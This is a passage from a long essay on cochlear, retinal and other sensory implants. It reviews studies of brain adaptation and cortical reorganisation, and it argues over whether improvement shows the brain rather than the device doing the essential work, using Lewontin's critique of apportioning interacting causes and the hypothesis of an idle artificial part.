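Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is the most practical way to follow the human brain's response over months. Wöstmann, Meineke and colleagues (2025), in *Neural alpha oscillations and auditory steady-state responses during adaptation*, tested 14 people with an implant in one ear about three weeks after activation and again about six months later. They played tones that pulsed in loudness either 4 times a second, which is close to the main rhythm of speech, or 40 times a second, and measured how strongly brain activity pulsed in step.

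Over the six months, the response to the slow pulsing fell relative to the response to the fast pulsing. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. A stronger response at the fast rate may mean the brain had become better at following rapid changes in sound. Other studies have found unusually large responses at slow rates in people with hearing loss, so Wöstmann and colleagues suggest that the fall at the slow rate reflects a recovering balance between excitation and inhibition. That would fit the findings in rats, although EEG can't detect inhibition at single synapses.

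The tones came from loudspeakers and reached both ears, so the other ear might have contributed as much to the change as the implant did. The study also had no comparison group, and the EEG measures didn't clearly correlate with individual performance.

The same study found no sign that attention had adapted. Participants reported a number spoken from one direction while a different number came from another. When people prepare to listen to one side, brain waves of about 10 cycles a second weaken in the opposite half of the brain relative to the other half. In these participants, attention affected the waves more in the half opposite the ear without an implant, which suggests that they favoured that ear. The bias was as strong after seven months as in the first month, whether the implant was on or off. However, the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone got about half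 the answers right, which could have hidden a change.

In *Cochlear implantation in adults with acquired single-sided deafness improves cortical processing*, Chen, Neff and colleagues came close to testing whether the brain's response to an implant becomes more like its response to ordinary sound. They followed ten adults who were deaf in one ear, before surgery and 3, 6 and 12 months after it, and compared them with ten people of similar age with normal hearing. Participants heard artificially degraded words in one ear at a time and rated how well they understood each one.

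The researchers measured how easily a computer could tell apart a person's brain responses to words of different difficulty. They then compared the resulting pattern, rather than raw brain waves, with that of the people with normal hearing. For words played to the implanted ear, the pattern showed no significant resemblance to the normal one at any session, even though participants' ratings of how well they understood those words improved. The clearest change was for words played to the other ear, which had always worked and was not operated on. The pattern for those words resembled the normal one more closely at 6 and 12 months than before surgery.

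Chen and colleagues think the implant supplies extra information that helps the brain make better use of the hearing ear. If so, this is reweighting on a large scale. The resemblance was strongest between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds after a word began, which is late enough to involve understanding the word as well as analysing its sound. Practice could also explain the result, because participants heard the same 216 words repeatedly and there was no control group of people with one deaf ear who took the tests without an implant. The negative result for the implanted ear is also hard to interpret, because the computer couldn't reliably distinguish easy words from difficult ones in those responses, which left little to compare with normal hearing. It would still be risky to assume that people understand speech better because their brain's response to the implant has become normal, since they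 may have learned to use an abnormal one.

### Scans of retinal implant users

In *Visual BOLD Response in Late Blind Subjects with Argus II Retinal Prosthesis*, Castaldi, Cicchini and colleagues (2016) looked for changes in the visual system itself. They scanned four people before and after they received the implant, using functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. All four had been blind for years from retinitis pigmentosa and could at most tell light from dark. The participants faced a flashing display with the implant switched off, so any response came from what remained of their natural sight.

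Before surgery, the flashes produced a weak response in the visual cortex, although none of the four people reported seeing them. After months of use, the average response in three of them was almost three times as large. It grew in both the primary visual cortex (V1) and the thalamus, which relays signals to V1. The fourth person had successful surgery but didn't follow the training or use the implant daily, and his response didn't rise significantly. The people whose responses grew most were also best at detecting a striped pattern with the implant on. Among all seven implant users, those who had had the implant longest did best at this task.

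The group was tiny. The scans show that an early part of the visual system had become more responsive to light, but they don't show the brain learning the implant's code, because the implant was off. Even the change in responsiveness may have started in the eye. Castaldi and colleagues mention that rats with active retinal implants produced more of a protein that protects retinal cells in one experiment, and they accept that something similar could have helped their patients. The case of the man who didn't use his implant is good evidence that the surgery alone wasn't responsible. But his idle implant delivered no current, so his case can't separate the effect of learning from that of months of electrical stimulation on the retina.

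Participants still couldn't see the flashes at the second scan, so the extra activity in V1 was evidently not enough to produce a conscious experience of light. Castaldi and colleagues note that several later visual areas showed no similar increase. A stronger response on a scan is therefore poor evidence that a person's perception has changed.

Even with the implant on, the same people never got better than chance at telling whether a striped pattern was drifting left or right. One proposed reason is that the implant stimulates nerve fibres passing underneath it as well as the cells nearby, which smears moving images. If that is right, learning could not recover the missing information, because the device does not deliver it.

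### When another sense moves in

The brain areas that serve a lost sense remain active. Caravaca-Rodriguez and colleagues describe how touch and hearing come to activate the visual cortex in blind people, and they leave open whether this helps or hinders someone who receives a retinal implant. One study cited by Castaldi and colleagues scanned two Argus II users while they felt objects. Touch activated V1 extensively in the person who had had the implant for 6 weeks, and much less in the person who had had it for 15 weeks. This might mean that V1 was returning to processing vision, but the two people may have differed before they received their implants.

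The traditional view is that such takeovers make cochlear implants less effective. Among children who became deaf before they learned to speak, those with stronger signs of takeover before surgery had worse results afterwards. An earlier brain-imaging study also found that adults whose auditory areas responded most to lip-reading understood speech less well. Partly for this reason, some clinicians advise new implant users not to rely on lip-reading.

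Anderson, Wiggins and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive benefit of cross-modal plasticity following cochlear implantation in deaf adults*, expected to confirm this view and found the opposite. They studied 15 profoundly deaf adults before surgery and six months after the implant was activated, measuring blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the scalp, a method that works safely with an implant. Over that period, the auditory areas' response to silent lip movements grew in six people and shrank in nine. The people whose response grew understood far more speech (the correlation was 0.77), and the link held after the researchers accounted for how long each person had been deaf. People whose auditory areas became more responsive to lip movements also tended to show a greater increase in response to sound, which is the reverse of what should happen if sight and hearing compete for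 the same territory.

Fifteen people is a small sample for a correlation, and this kind of measurement doesn't repeat very reliably over a few months. In the group as a whole, the response to lip-reading across both sides of the brain didn't change significantly. It fell on the right side, but it fell about as much in people with normal hearing, so the implant may not have caused the drop.

It isn't clear that sight had taken over any of the auditory region in these adults. Lip movements and voices carry the same words, and parts of the region respond to both in people with normal hearing. Anderson and colleagues point out that their method averages over millions of nerve cells, so they may have been measuring cells that had always combined the two senses. Participants might also have been imagining the words as they watched. On either account, learning to use an implant strengthened an existing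 link between sight and hearing.

### The case against reorganisation

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer extend this kind of explanation to the whole field in *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023). They re-examined ten of the best-known studies that seemed to show reorganisation, which they define as an area of cortex taking on a qualitatively new function. They accept that brains change after injury, sensory loss and training, but argue that these changes strengthen or refine abilities the areas already had.

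Their explanation of what happens after the loss of a finger is that weaker inputs to its patch of cortex gain influence when the strongest input disappears. The neighbouring fingers can then seem to take over the patch without any new connections forming. In classic experiments on monkeys, the patch that had responded to the lost finger came to respond to its neighbours. But when Makin's group temporarily numbed one finger in human volunteers, they found that its patch already carried information about the other fingers.

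Makin and Krakauer also discuss cats born deaf, in which parts of the auditory cortex seem to have switched to vision. But when researchers fit such a cat with a cochlear implant, its auditory cortex responds straight away. If the area had really become visual, it should have needed long retraining first.

Older research on amputation mostly compared amputees with other people, so nobody knew what the amputees' brains had been like before. Schone and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, avoided this problem by scanning three adults before a planned amputation and following them afterwards, in one case for five years. Participants moved their fingers and lips before the operation, and afterwards they moved their lips and tried to move their missing fingers. The hand's map in the cortex stayed much the same, and the nearby map of the lips did not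 spread into it. A computer program trained to identify finger movements on the scans from before surgery could still identify attempted movements afterwards.

The results from three people show that the map can survive, but not that it always does. Amputees may keep their map active by trying to move the missing hand, and the cut nerves in the stump may continue to send signals. A person who has lost both eyes has no obvious equivalent of either. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the auditory cortex of someone who went deaf as an adult is largely intact when they receive an implant.

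A map that survives so well may also be hard to change. *Chronic Use of a Sensitized Bionic Hand Does Not Remap the Sense of Touch* (Ortiz-Catalan et al., 2020) studied people with an artificial hand that stimulated the remaining nerves of the arm when it touched something. The surgeons couldn't control exactly which nerve fibres an electrode would stimulate, so an object might press on a sensor in the artificial thumb while the user felt the touch on another part of the missing hand. The users could see each contact, which gave them constant evidence that the feeling was in the wrong place, but after as much as a year of daily use they still felt it in the same place.

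The experiment had very few participants, and findings from one type of sensation may not apply to others. Still, it tested the percept itself and found no change. Users could learn what the misplaced touch meant without feeling it move, much as Argus II recipients learned that a certain vertical flash was a pole.

Castaldi and colleagues describe MM, a man who went blind at three and regained some vision 40 years later. More than ten years after that, researchers found that his brain's visual responses had still not changed. His retina was sending signals to the brain through natural pathways, so an unusual artificial code can't explain the lack of change. His visual system had missed most of its childhood development, and adult experience did not make up for it.

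### New organisation or new use?

The strongest counterexample to this stability is pitch, which shifted by as much as two octaves in some hybrid implant users. Pitch may have shifted when touch did not because these listeners often hear the same sound naturally and through the implant at once, so the mismatch occurs within a single sense. Users of the artificial hand had to compare touch with sight. But the women in Dorman's study could compare their implant with a whole normal ear, and the implant's pitch still stayed too high for years, so no simple rule seems to cover all three groups.

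Even a shift of two octaves isn't reorganisation in Makin and Krakauer's sense. The auditory system still processes sound, and the electrode comes to produce a pitch that the listener could presumably hear already. The shift changes only which pitch on an existing scale a given pattern of nerve activity evokes. Similarly, the synaptic changes in Glennon's rats altered which electrodes a cell in the auditory cortex responded to, but the cell still responded to signals from the ear.

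Makin and Krakauer's view makes a prediction that could fail: an area will show some trace of its later role before the injury or the implant. A critic could still object, with some force, that no experiment could show reorganisation if every change counts as strengthening something that was already there, since almost every part of the cortex has at least faint connections with many others. The prediction held for the numbed finger. Researchers could test it for implants by checking whether the auditory areas that respond to lip-reading after surgery also did so before the person went deaf, although they would have to scan people years before knowing who would need an implant.

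Nobody has measured how much of an implant user's progress comes from each process. But in adults who once heard or saw, none of the recorded changes requires a brain area to take on a new kind of work. Their improvement seems to come mostly, and perhaps entirely, from using existing organisation in new ways. The brain responds more strongly, weights its existing inputs differently, and links familiar words and shapes to an unfamiliar signal. This conclusion is less secure for people born deaf or blind, because their brains developed without the sense the implant is meant to provide and may have much less existing organisation to use.

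## Does improvement show that the brain is doing the essential work?

If most of an implant user's improvement comes from the brain, it is tempting to credit the brain with everything the person can now perceive, and to treat the implant as little more than a source of raw material. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The device has stayed the same since switch-on.
2. The brain has changed.
3. The person now perceives better.
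4. So the brain is doing the essential work.

The first premise is rarely exactly true, because clinicians adjust the device's settings, but a researcher could keep them fixed for a year. The second has good support, at least from Glennon's rats, which learned faster when researchers stimulated the brainstem without changing the implant. If all three premises are true of a patient, they support the conclusion that the change in her brain explains her gain, because an unchanged device can't explain why she understands more than she did a year ago.

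But the fourth step is about how she understands any speech at all. Someone who practises on the same violin for a year will play much better by the end. Practice explains the improvement, but the player still needs a violin to play. A factor that stays constant doesn't explain a change, so it is easy to conclude, mistakenly, that it does nothing.

The same reasoning would also show that the device is doing the essential work. Suppose a patient swaps an old speech processor for a better one and her score jumps that afternoon. Her brain has stayed the same, but the device has changed and she perceives better. The two arguments have the same form, and they can't both be right if only one part does the essential work.

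Part of the difficulty is that "essential" is ambiguous. If it means only that the patient would understand nothing without her brain, the claim is true, but the same is true of the device. If it means that the brain does most of the work, we need some way of dividing the work between brain and device. If it means that her experience takes place in her brain, that may well be true, but her improvement could not show it.

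### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A woman who is completely deaf without her implant is asked to repeat sentences from audio-only recordings. She is tested in the week the implant is activated and again a year later, each time once with the device on and once with it off. The scores are the percentages of words she repeats correctly.

| | Device off | Device on |
|---|---|---|
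| Week of activation | 2 | 20 |
| One year later | 2 | 60 |

The 2% comes from lucky guesses. The device's contribution, the score with it on minus the score with it off, was 18 points in the first week and 58 points a year later. So its contribution more than tripled, although the device itself did not change.

The 58 points can be divided between the device and learning in two ways, depending on which is added first, and both are correct. In the first week, switching on the device raised her score from 2 to 20, and learning then raised it to 60, so the device gets 18 points and learning gets 40. A year later, before she puts on her processor in the morning, she scores 2 despite everything she has learned. Switching on the device raises her score to 60, so by this calculation the device gets all 58 points and learning gets none.

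Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the state of the other. Here learning adds 40 points with the device on and nothing with it off, so the whole gain is an interaction. Interactions are sometimes artefacts of the scale and disappear if the researcher uses, say, logarithms instead of percentages. This one can't be, because on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, the two with the device off stay equal and the two with it on stay different.

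Averaging the two calculations attributes 38 of the 58 points to the device and 20 to learning. Economists use a rule like this to divide a joint profit between partners. It may be a fair way to share money, but the listener's understanding isn't divided into 20 points' worth that happens in her brain and 38 that happens in the implant.

Her score with the device off didn't change, so she can't have improved by recovering some natural hearing or by learning to do the test without sound. But she may have improved at a general skill that needs some sound to work on. For example, she may have become better at guessing words from their context, which she can't do with the device off because she hears no context.

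The table's scores with the device on are close to those of real patients. *Effects of Preoperative Factors on the Learning Curves* (Stronks, Arendsen and colleagues, 2025) followed 533 adults in the Netherlands who had lost their hearing after the age of four. They identified 51% of the speech sounds in a list of short words a week after their implants were activated, and about 78% after four years. By the paper's conversion formula, that is a rise from roughly 19% to 54% of whole words. Half of the patients had made four fifths of their improvement within about six weeks. The clinic tested them only with the implant on, so these results correspond to just one column of the table.

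### Why the credit can't be shared out

Geneticists have long argued about a similar mistake. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) objected to attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two men build a wall by both laying bricks, you can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But suppose one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying. Comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the finished wall would then be a senseless way to work out how much of it each man built. Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single result, it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities of that result to each.

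The usual way around this is to ask about differences between individuals. A researcher can't say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes, but can use the analysis of variance to ask how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin thought this method replaced the original question with another one almost without anyone noticing. Its results are also "local", because they depend on which genes and environments are common in the population.

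This would go wrong with implants. If every patient in a clinic had the same model of implant with the same settings, the device couldn't account for any of the variation in their scores, so an analysis of variance would put its share at zero. Yet if the clinic switched off all the implants, nearly everyone would score close to nothing. In a second clinic, where the patients had very similar hearing histories but half of the implants had lost most of their electrodes, the device would account for most of the variation, even though implants and brains work in the same way in both clinics.

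Lewontin allowed one exception. If each factor makes the same difference whatever the state of the other, their effects add up and each can fairly be given a share, as with the two bricklayers. The invented patient is very far from meeting this condition, since learning does nothing for her without the device.

Lewontin wanted instead a table of the result for every combination of genes and environment. He thought this was impossible to get for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a range of environments. Implant researchers are in a better position because they can switch the device off, disable some of its electrodes or reload last year's settings, and test the same brain each time on the same afternoon. But they can't return a trained brain to its untrained state, so they have only one chance to fill in the row for the untrained brain.

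Comparisons between people can still be useful. Northcott (2006) points out in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that one of two entangled causes may account for more of the variation across a population, even when it makes no sense to credit either one in a single case. Northcott considers the analysis of variance a poor tool for measuring even this, and proposes a different one. But it is reasonable to ask which cause accounts for more of the variation, and for implants it often appears to be the brain.

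### Similar devices, different histories

The best evidence for the brain's role comes from people with similar implants but very different results. In *Beyond cochlear implants*, Moore and Shannon (2009) say that the auditory system can interpret speech from an implant's highly impoverished signal, but does so well only in people who developed language before they went deaf or who received their implant very young. They suggest that helping the brain learn to use an implant may matter as much as improving the implant.

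*Cochlear implantation outcomes in adults* reports that 82% of adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak gained at least 15 percentage points on speech tests, compared with 53.4% of those whose hearing loss began earlier.

A more detailed comparison suggests that the benefit of an implant depends on how much someone heard early in life. In *Long-Term Asymmetric Hearing Affects Cochlear Implantation Outcomes Differently in Adults*, people who had lost their hearing after learning to speak scored about 48% on average with the implant alone, whether it was in their better or poorer ear. People whose hearing loss began before they learned to speak scored 46.5% with the implant in the better ear, but only 19.3% with it in the poorer ear.

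A poorer ear isn't enough to explain the low scores, since it made no difference to the people who lost their hearing later. More likely, the brain never learned in childhood to use signals from that ear. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the low-scoring group had only 28 people, surgeons didn't choose ears at random, and an ear that has been poor since infancy may have fewer working nerve cells than one that failed at 50.

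In children, timing seems to matter even more. *Audiovisual spoken word training can promote or impede auditory-only perceptual learning* cites research on children who were born deaf or became deaf soon after. Each year that implantation was delayed during very early childhood was associated with slower language development. Many researchers took such results as evidence of a critical period, after which the brain can no longer adapt well enough. More recently, researchers have increasingly accepted that late implants can help too.

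Some people who receive cochlear implants late do very well. *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* describes 34 adults who had been profoundly deaf since before they learned to speak. A year after implantation, their scores for two-syllable words in quiet ranged from zero to 100%. The most successful 44% of patients averaged 65%, about the same as people who went deaf later in life. So early deafness makes a poor result more likely, but it doesn't determine how well a particular person will do.

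These comparisons are good evidence that the brain's history affects how much speech people understand, but much weaker evidence about conscious hearing. According to *Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation*, studies have consistently found that people who went deaf early and received an implant late are highly satisfied with it, even when they hardly understand speech any better. One suggestion is that small improvements in hearing, presumably things like noticing a doorbell or a car, are enough to please them.

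Someone who hears the doorbell but can't follow a sentence is conscious of sound. The low speech score shows that turning the implant's signal into words takes a brain with the right history. It doesn't show that hearing the signal at all takes such a history, and it certainly doesn't show that a system made of some other material wouldn't hear it. Everyone in these comparisons has a living brain, so the comparisons can't test whether one is necessary.

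### The unexplained remainder

Another argument that the brain is doing the essential work starts from how poorly doctors can predict results. Blamey, Artieres and colleagues (2013), in *Factors affecting auditory performance of postlinguistically deaf adults using cochlear implants*, collected records of 2,251 patients from 15 centres in Australia, Europe and North America. The centres used different speech tests in different languages, so the researchers ranked each patient against others at the same centre, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Four factors affected a patient's rank: how long they had been severely deaf, how old they were when this began, what had caused it, and how long they had used the implant. Experience with the implant mattered most, but together the four factors explained only about 10% of the variation. An earlier study of about 800 patients had explained 21%.

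Blamey and colleagues think much of the other 90% may come from the tests themselves, which typically contain few items, so the same person can score quite differently on two occasions. The rest could include the effects of anything the researchers left out, in the device, the ear or the patient's life, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 90% to the brain.

The unexplained share of the variation shrinks when researchers include more factors. *Pre-, Per- and Postoperative Factors Affecting Performance of Postlinguistically Deaf Adults* (Lazard, Vincent and colleagues, 2012) used the same group of patients and explained 22% of the variation with nine factors. Two of the added factors concerned the device. Patients with the best-performing brand ranked 14 points higher on average than patients with the worst, and those with more than 85% of their electrodes working did better than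 those with fewer. In *Cochlear Implantation Outcomes in Genotyped Subjects with Sensorineural Hearing Loss*, which covers 211 people, a model with every available factor explained 44.1% of the variation, while one with only the factors that had a significant effect explained 19%. The unexplained share for the same people was therefore 56% or 81%, depending on the model.

Some findings in these studies do favour the brain. When Lazard and colleagues analysed each ear separately, the natural hearing left in a patient's better ear predicted results more strongly than the hearing left in the implanted ear. The reverse would be expected if the state of the implanted ear were what counted. They infer that what matters is whether the brain has gone without sound. Wearing hearing aids before surgery also helped. Patients who had worn none ranked 0.83 points lower for each year of severe deafness,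 compared with 0.45 points for those who had worn two. But the effect of the better ear was only marginal once all nine factors were analysed together, and people who keep wearing hearing aids may differ from others in unrecorded ways.

In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, the biologist Peter Taylor criticises Lewontin for using examples that don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The distinction matters here because knowing that patients with ten years of severe deafness tend to do worse doesn't tell us whether the reason is fewer nerve cells in the ear, altered connections in the cortex or less practice at conversation. "Brand" has the same problem, since it covers the electrodes, the software and everything else that one company does differently from another.

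The device's settings may also explain some apparent differences between patients. *Evaluative audiometry after cochlear implant provision* excluded patients whose cause of deafness might have worsened their results. Among the rest, predicted scores were unrelated to actual scores after six months. When simple hearing measurements made after the operation were added, the model explained 55% of the variation, and the researchers trace much of this to settings that clinicians could improve, especially for very quiet sounds. They warn that a model built to explain results after the fact can mislead. A patient who has trouble with quiet sounds might also have a damaged nerve. Still, if the researchers are even partly right, some patients whose brains seem to learn slowly have badly adjusted implants.

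The device also affects how much there is to learn. In Blamey and colleagues' study, patients rose about 20 places in the rankings over the first three and a half years, with most of the rise early on. In the earlier study, they had risen about 10. Blamey and colleagues think the most likely reasons for the difference are better implants and sound processing, together with patients who were more able to benefit from them. They cite an estimate that average sentence scores rose from under 40% with 1990s processors to over 80% with modern ones. Doctors had also begun operating on people with more hearing left, so better devices don't explain all of that gain. Still, it would be odd to treat the faster learning as a sign that the device was contributing less.

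### Learning with healthy ears and eyes

People with undamaged senses also improve when they have to cope with a poor signal. Researchers often simulate a cochlear implant with noise-vocoded speech. Software splits a recording into a few frequency bands, removes the fine detail in each, and replaces it with a band of hissing noise that rises and falls in loudness as the original did. The result sounds like a harsh whisper. Many people understand little of it at first, but they generally understand more with practice.

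Rassia and Pezaris (2018), in *Improvement in reading performance through training with simulated thalamic visual prostheses*, did something similar for sight. They are developing an implant for the thalamus and wanted to know how quickly people might learn to use it. Sighted volunteers read short sentences shown on a screen only as patterns of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated phosphenes, which moved with the reader's gaze. Six people completed 40 sessions over about eight weeks, with 40 new sentences in each session.

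With 500 phosphenes, the volunteers read 13% of the words correctly in the first session and 84% in the last. Some of the sentences appeared as ordinary clear text, and their reading speed on these did not change significantly, from 151 words a minute in the second week to 158 in the last. The improvement with phosphenes therefore wasn't just a result of getting better at reading English, which was a foreign language for all of them.

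This is a clear case of the brain changing while the signal stayed constant, and no part of the pathway was artificial. The volunteers had healthy retinas and optic nerves. If improvement showed that the brain was doing the essential work and the part that supplies its signals was not, it would also show that the volunteers' own eyes were not doing the essential work. The volunteers' progress gives no further reason to believe this, though someone who already believes that visual experience takes place in the cortex might accept it. People improve because a signal is unfamiliar or poor, and a signal from healthy eyes can be both.

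The experiment also shows what a better device can do without any learning. With 2,000 phosphenes, the same volunteers read 84% of the words correctly in their first session. Quadrupling the number of phosphenes immediately improved their accuracy as much as eight weeks of practice did, and it improved their speed more. Practice with 500 phosphenes took them from 2 words a minute to 17, whereas with 2,000 they started at 38. Rassia and Pezaris are wary of the accuracy comparison because scores close to 100% have little room to rise. They estimate, mainly from speed, that the training was worth about as much as doubling the number of phosphenes.

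Whether practice or the number of phosphenes matters more has no good answer. Even which pattern benefited more from practice depends on whether improvement is measured in words a minute or as a ratio. The volunteers gained 15 words a minute with 500 phosphenes and 39 with 2,000, so practice seems to have helped more with the better signal. As a ratio, it seems to have helped more with the worse one, because they became more than eight times as fast with 500 phosphenes and only twice as fast with 2,000.

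The simulation is easier to read with than a real implant would be. Its phosphenes had regular shapes and stayed in place, whereas a real retinal implant can produce a different shape from one pulse to the next. The volunteers could also see normally for the rest of the day. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a blind person would read, but they are good evidence that learning and signal quality can each make a large difference.

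### What a necessary part does

The invented patient scores 60 with her device on and 2 with it off. The device is therefore a necessary cause of her understanding speech as things stand, though she wouldn't need it if she had a working ear. This refutes the claim that her brain now does everything, but it doesn't show that the device is part of what realizes her experience of sound. Her score also falls to 2 if she takes the battery out of her processor, and nobody thinks the battery is part of what realizes that experience.

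The device does more than a battery, because it carries detailed information about sound. If a clinician disables one electrode or changes the frequencies assigned to another, what the user hears may change in a specific way, whereas a battery either works or doesn't. But this doesn't show that the user's experience takes place in the device, since a telephone line also carries detailed information about a voice and the listener's experience doesn't take place there.

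The same scepticism applies to the brain region that changed with learning. Suppose scans show that a patch of the patient's cortex changed over the year in step with her score, and that her score drops from 60 back to 20 when researchers briefly suppress the patch. The patch is then a necessary cause of her improvement. It might be part of what realizes the sound of a voice, but it might instead direct her attention before she hears the sound, or help her settle on a word afterwards. Stimulating the locus coeruleus helped Glennon's rats learn, but it would be strange to conclude that their hearing took place there.

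A brain region can change a great deal without producing any experience of what it responds to. Castaldi's participants still couldn't see the flashes, although their visual cortex had begun to respond to them much more strongly. A region could also produce an experience without changing much. For years, the women in Dorman's study heard voices through their implants as too high, and whatever realizes that experience may have hardly changed, even while other parts of their brains adapted.

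There are good reasons, including dreams, to think that experience takes place in the brain and not in the ear or the eye. Those reasons don't depend on whether implant users improve after the first day.

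## Could the brain be making up for a part that contributes nothing?

A surgeon removes a small diseased patch of a man's cortex and puts a chip in its place. For a few weeks he has trouble finding words. Six months later he speaks as well as ever, and everyone concludes that the chip works. Then an engineer discovers that a wire broke in the third week. The chip has done nothing since, and the tissue around it has taken over the function of the missing patch.

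Nobody has such a chip yet, but the story shows the confound in its most damaging form. A cochlear implant user who has learned the device's signals still needs the device, whereas this man doesn't need his. On the idle-part hypothesis, a function survives a replacement because surviving tissue compensates by doing what the lost part did, while the artificial part contributes nothing. If that is true of a device, the person's recovery isn't evidence that artificial parts can carry conscious function. It isn't evidence against that claim either, since a chip with a broken wire hasn't really been tested.

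### What the brain can take over without a device

Brains sometimes make up for lost tissue remarkably well, especially when the loss is slow, which makes the hypothesis less far-fetched.

Gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells, provide striking examples. A low-grade glioma can grow for years before anyone finds it. *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain*, by Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, contrasts these tumours with strokes. A stroke can destroy one ability and leave others intact, which suggests that each region has its own job and that other regions can't easily learn it. Yet a low-grade glioma may affect even more cortex, and surgeons may cut that cortex out, without any impairment. The researchers built a computer model to explain how both outcomes could occur in the same brain.

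The usual explanation is that a stroke kills tissue within hours, while a slow tumour gives the rest of the brain time to adjust. According to *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours*, a 2025 review, the brain recruits distant areas in both hemispheres much more efficiently when a tumour grows slowly than after a sudden injury. The review cites Hayashi and colleagues, who found that, with a slow glioma in the primary motor cortex, the area that controlled movement had shifted backwards across the central sulcus, the groove that normally separates it from the area for touch.

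Surgeons can sometimes observe this process partway through. During an operation, they briefly disable a small patch of the brain with an electric current and see whether the patient falters at a task. *Neuroplasticity*, a review of research on glioma patients, describes people who had this mapping done at two separate operations. Some patches that were critical at the first were no longer critical at the second. People with larger tumours showed less change between operations, perhaps because their brains had done most of their adjusting before the first one.

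The comparison with stroke isn't a controlled experiment. Surgeons use the mapping to avoid cutting out critical tissue, which is partly why patients do so well. Strokes may also damage the long fibres beneath the cortex, which could be harder to replace than the cortex itself. Comparing gliomas with each other gives better evidence that speed matters, since the review reports that fast-growing ones cause obvious deficits more often. But they are also more destructive in other ways.

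Some people live with only half of the cerebral cortex. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had lost a whole hemisphere in childhood, in an operation that surgeons typically use to treat severe epilepsy. They had the operation at ages ranging from three months to 11 years. As adults they scored between 91 and 118 for verbal comprehension, on a scale where the average is 100. Their scores on visual puzzles were lower, between 72 and 95.

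The researchers looked at seven networks, groups of brain regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together even when a person is resting. All seven were present in the remaining hemisphere, and the links within each one were about as strong as in other people. The links between different networks were unusually strong, and in four of the six participants they were above the 95th percentile of a comparison group of 1,482 people. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that this extra communication might help to support thought and conscious experience with half the usual tissue. But the participants with the greatest difficulties seemed to have the least typical connections, which hints at the opposite. Six people are too few to tell whether the strong links help to compensate for the missing tissue or are a symptom of the damage.

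The researchers chose these six patients because they were doing well. The patients were also young at the time of surgery, and in most cases the affected hemisphere had been causing trouble for a year or more, which gave the other one time to adapt. But Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who lost the use of nearly a whole hemisphere after a massive stroke in adulthood. Six years later he was high-functioning, and the links between his brain networks were also stronger than usual. So neither youth nor a gradual loss seems strictly necessary, though we can't tell from one case how common such a recovery is.

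Compensation also has limits. People who lose a hemisphere are typically weak on one side of the body and blind in one half of the visual field, although Kliemann and colleagues note that even these problems may ease somewhat. Many recover language almost completely, even after losing the hemisphere that was dominant for it. An idle chip would therefore be more likely to go undetected in a language area than in the visual cortex.

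Makin and Krakauer would probably say that the surviving tissue is strengthening abilities it already had rather than learning a new kind of work. This makes no difference to the idle-part hypothesis, because the man with the broken wire speaks well without the chip's help in either case.

### A chip that may have helped without replacing anything

One real device, the artificial silicon retina, came close to being an idle part. The company Optobionics developed this small chip for people with retinitis pigmentosa, and surgeons placed it under the retina, where the photoreceptors had died. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* explains that a chip placed there is meant to replace photoreceptors directly, by turning the light that falls on each point into an electrical signal at that point.

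In a pilot study published in 2004, six people lived with the chip for up to 18 months. Their vision improved, even in parts of the retina far from the chip, where it couldn't have been standing in for photoreceptors. In *The Artificial Silicon Retina in Retinitis Pigmentosa Patients*, Chow, Bittner and Pardue (2010) attribute the gains in sharpness, contrast and colour to "neurotrophic rescue". They propose that weak currents from the chip led the living retina to produce substances that protect nerve cells, and that impaired cells began to work better.

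If so, the chip worked as a treatment but not as a replacement, and the patients' own cells were doing all the work of seeing. Someone who knew only that a silicon chip had been implanted in the eye and that sight had improved might easily have concluded that the chip was doing part of that work.

The evidence for the rescue is thin. Chow and colleagues were still unsure whether the effect would appear in other patients, or even whether anyone could measure such patients' vision reliably. They implanted the chip in four more people to find out. In a separate phase II trial, some patients saw better for up to two years, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Artificial silicon retina microchip improves vision in some RP patients* (2007). By then Optobionics was bankrupt, and a larger trial depended on someone buying the company. *Current understanding on Retinitis Pigmentosa*, a 2025 review, still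 credits the chip with unexpected neurotrophic effects.

Attempts to produce the same kind of rescue with a drug have been disappointing. *Retinitis Pigmentosa*, a review from 2023, describes trials of an implant that slowly releases one protective protein, ciliary neurotrophic factor, into the eye. An early trial suggested some benefit, but later randomised trials found no significant improvement in sharpness of vision or in sensitivity across the visual field, either after a year or after five to eight years. The explanation could still be right, because an electric current might cause the retina to release other proteins, or several at once. *Transpalpebral electrical stimulation for the treatment of retinitis pigmentosa* sets out a trial of current alone, delivered through the eyelid, so any benefit would not depend on an implant.

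There are also more mundane explanations for the gains. The surgery might have stimulated the retina to repair itself, or the patients might have got better at the tests or tried harder because they were hopeful. In each case, as in the rescue account, the chip isn't doing the photoreceptors' job.

A cortical implant could mislead people in the same way. If a blind woman's optic nerve still carried a faint signal, months of stimulation might make her visual cortex more responsive to it, and she might begin to notice people walking past. The implant would have improved her sight, but she would be seeing with her own eyes. Castaldi's participants showed a trace of something similar. Their visual cortex came to respond more strongly to light even with the implant off, though they never reported seeing the light.

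### Schneider's chip test

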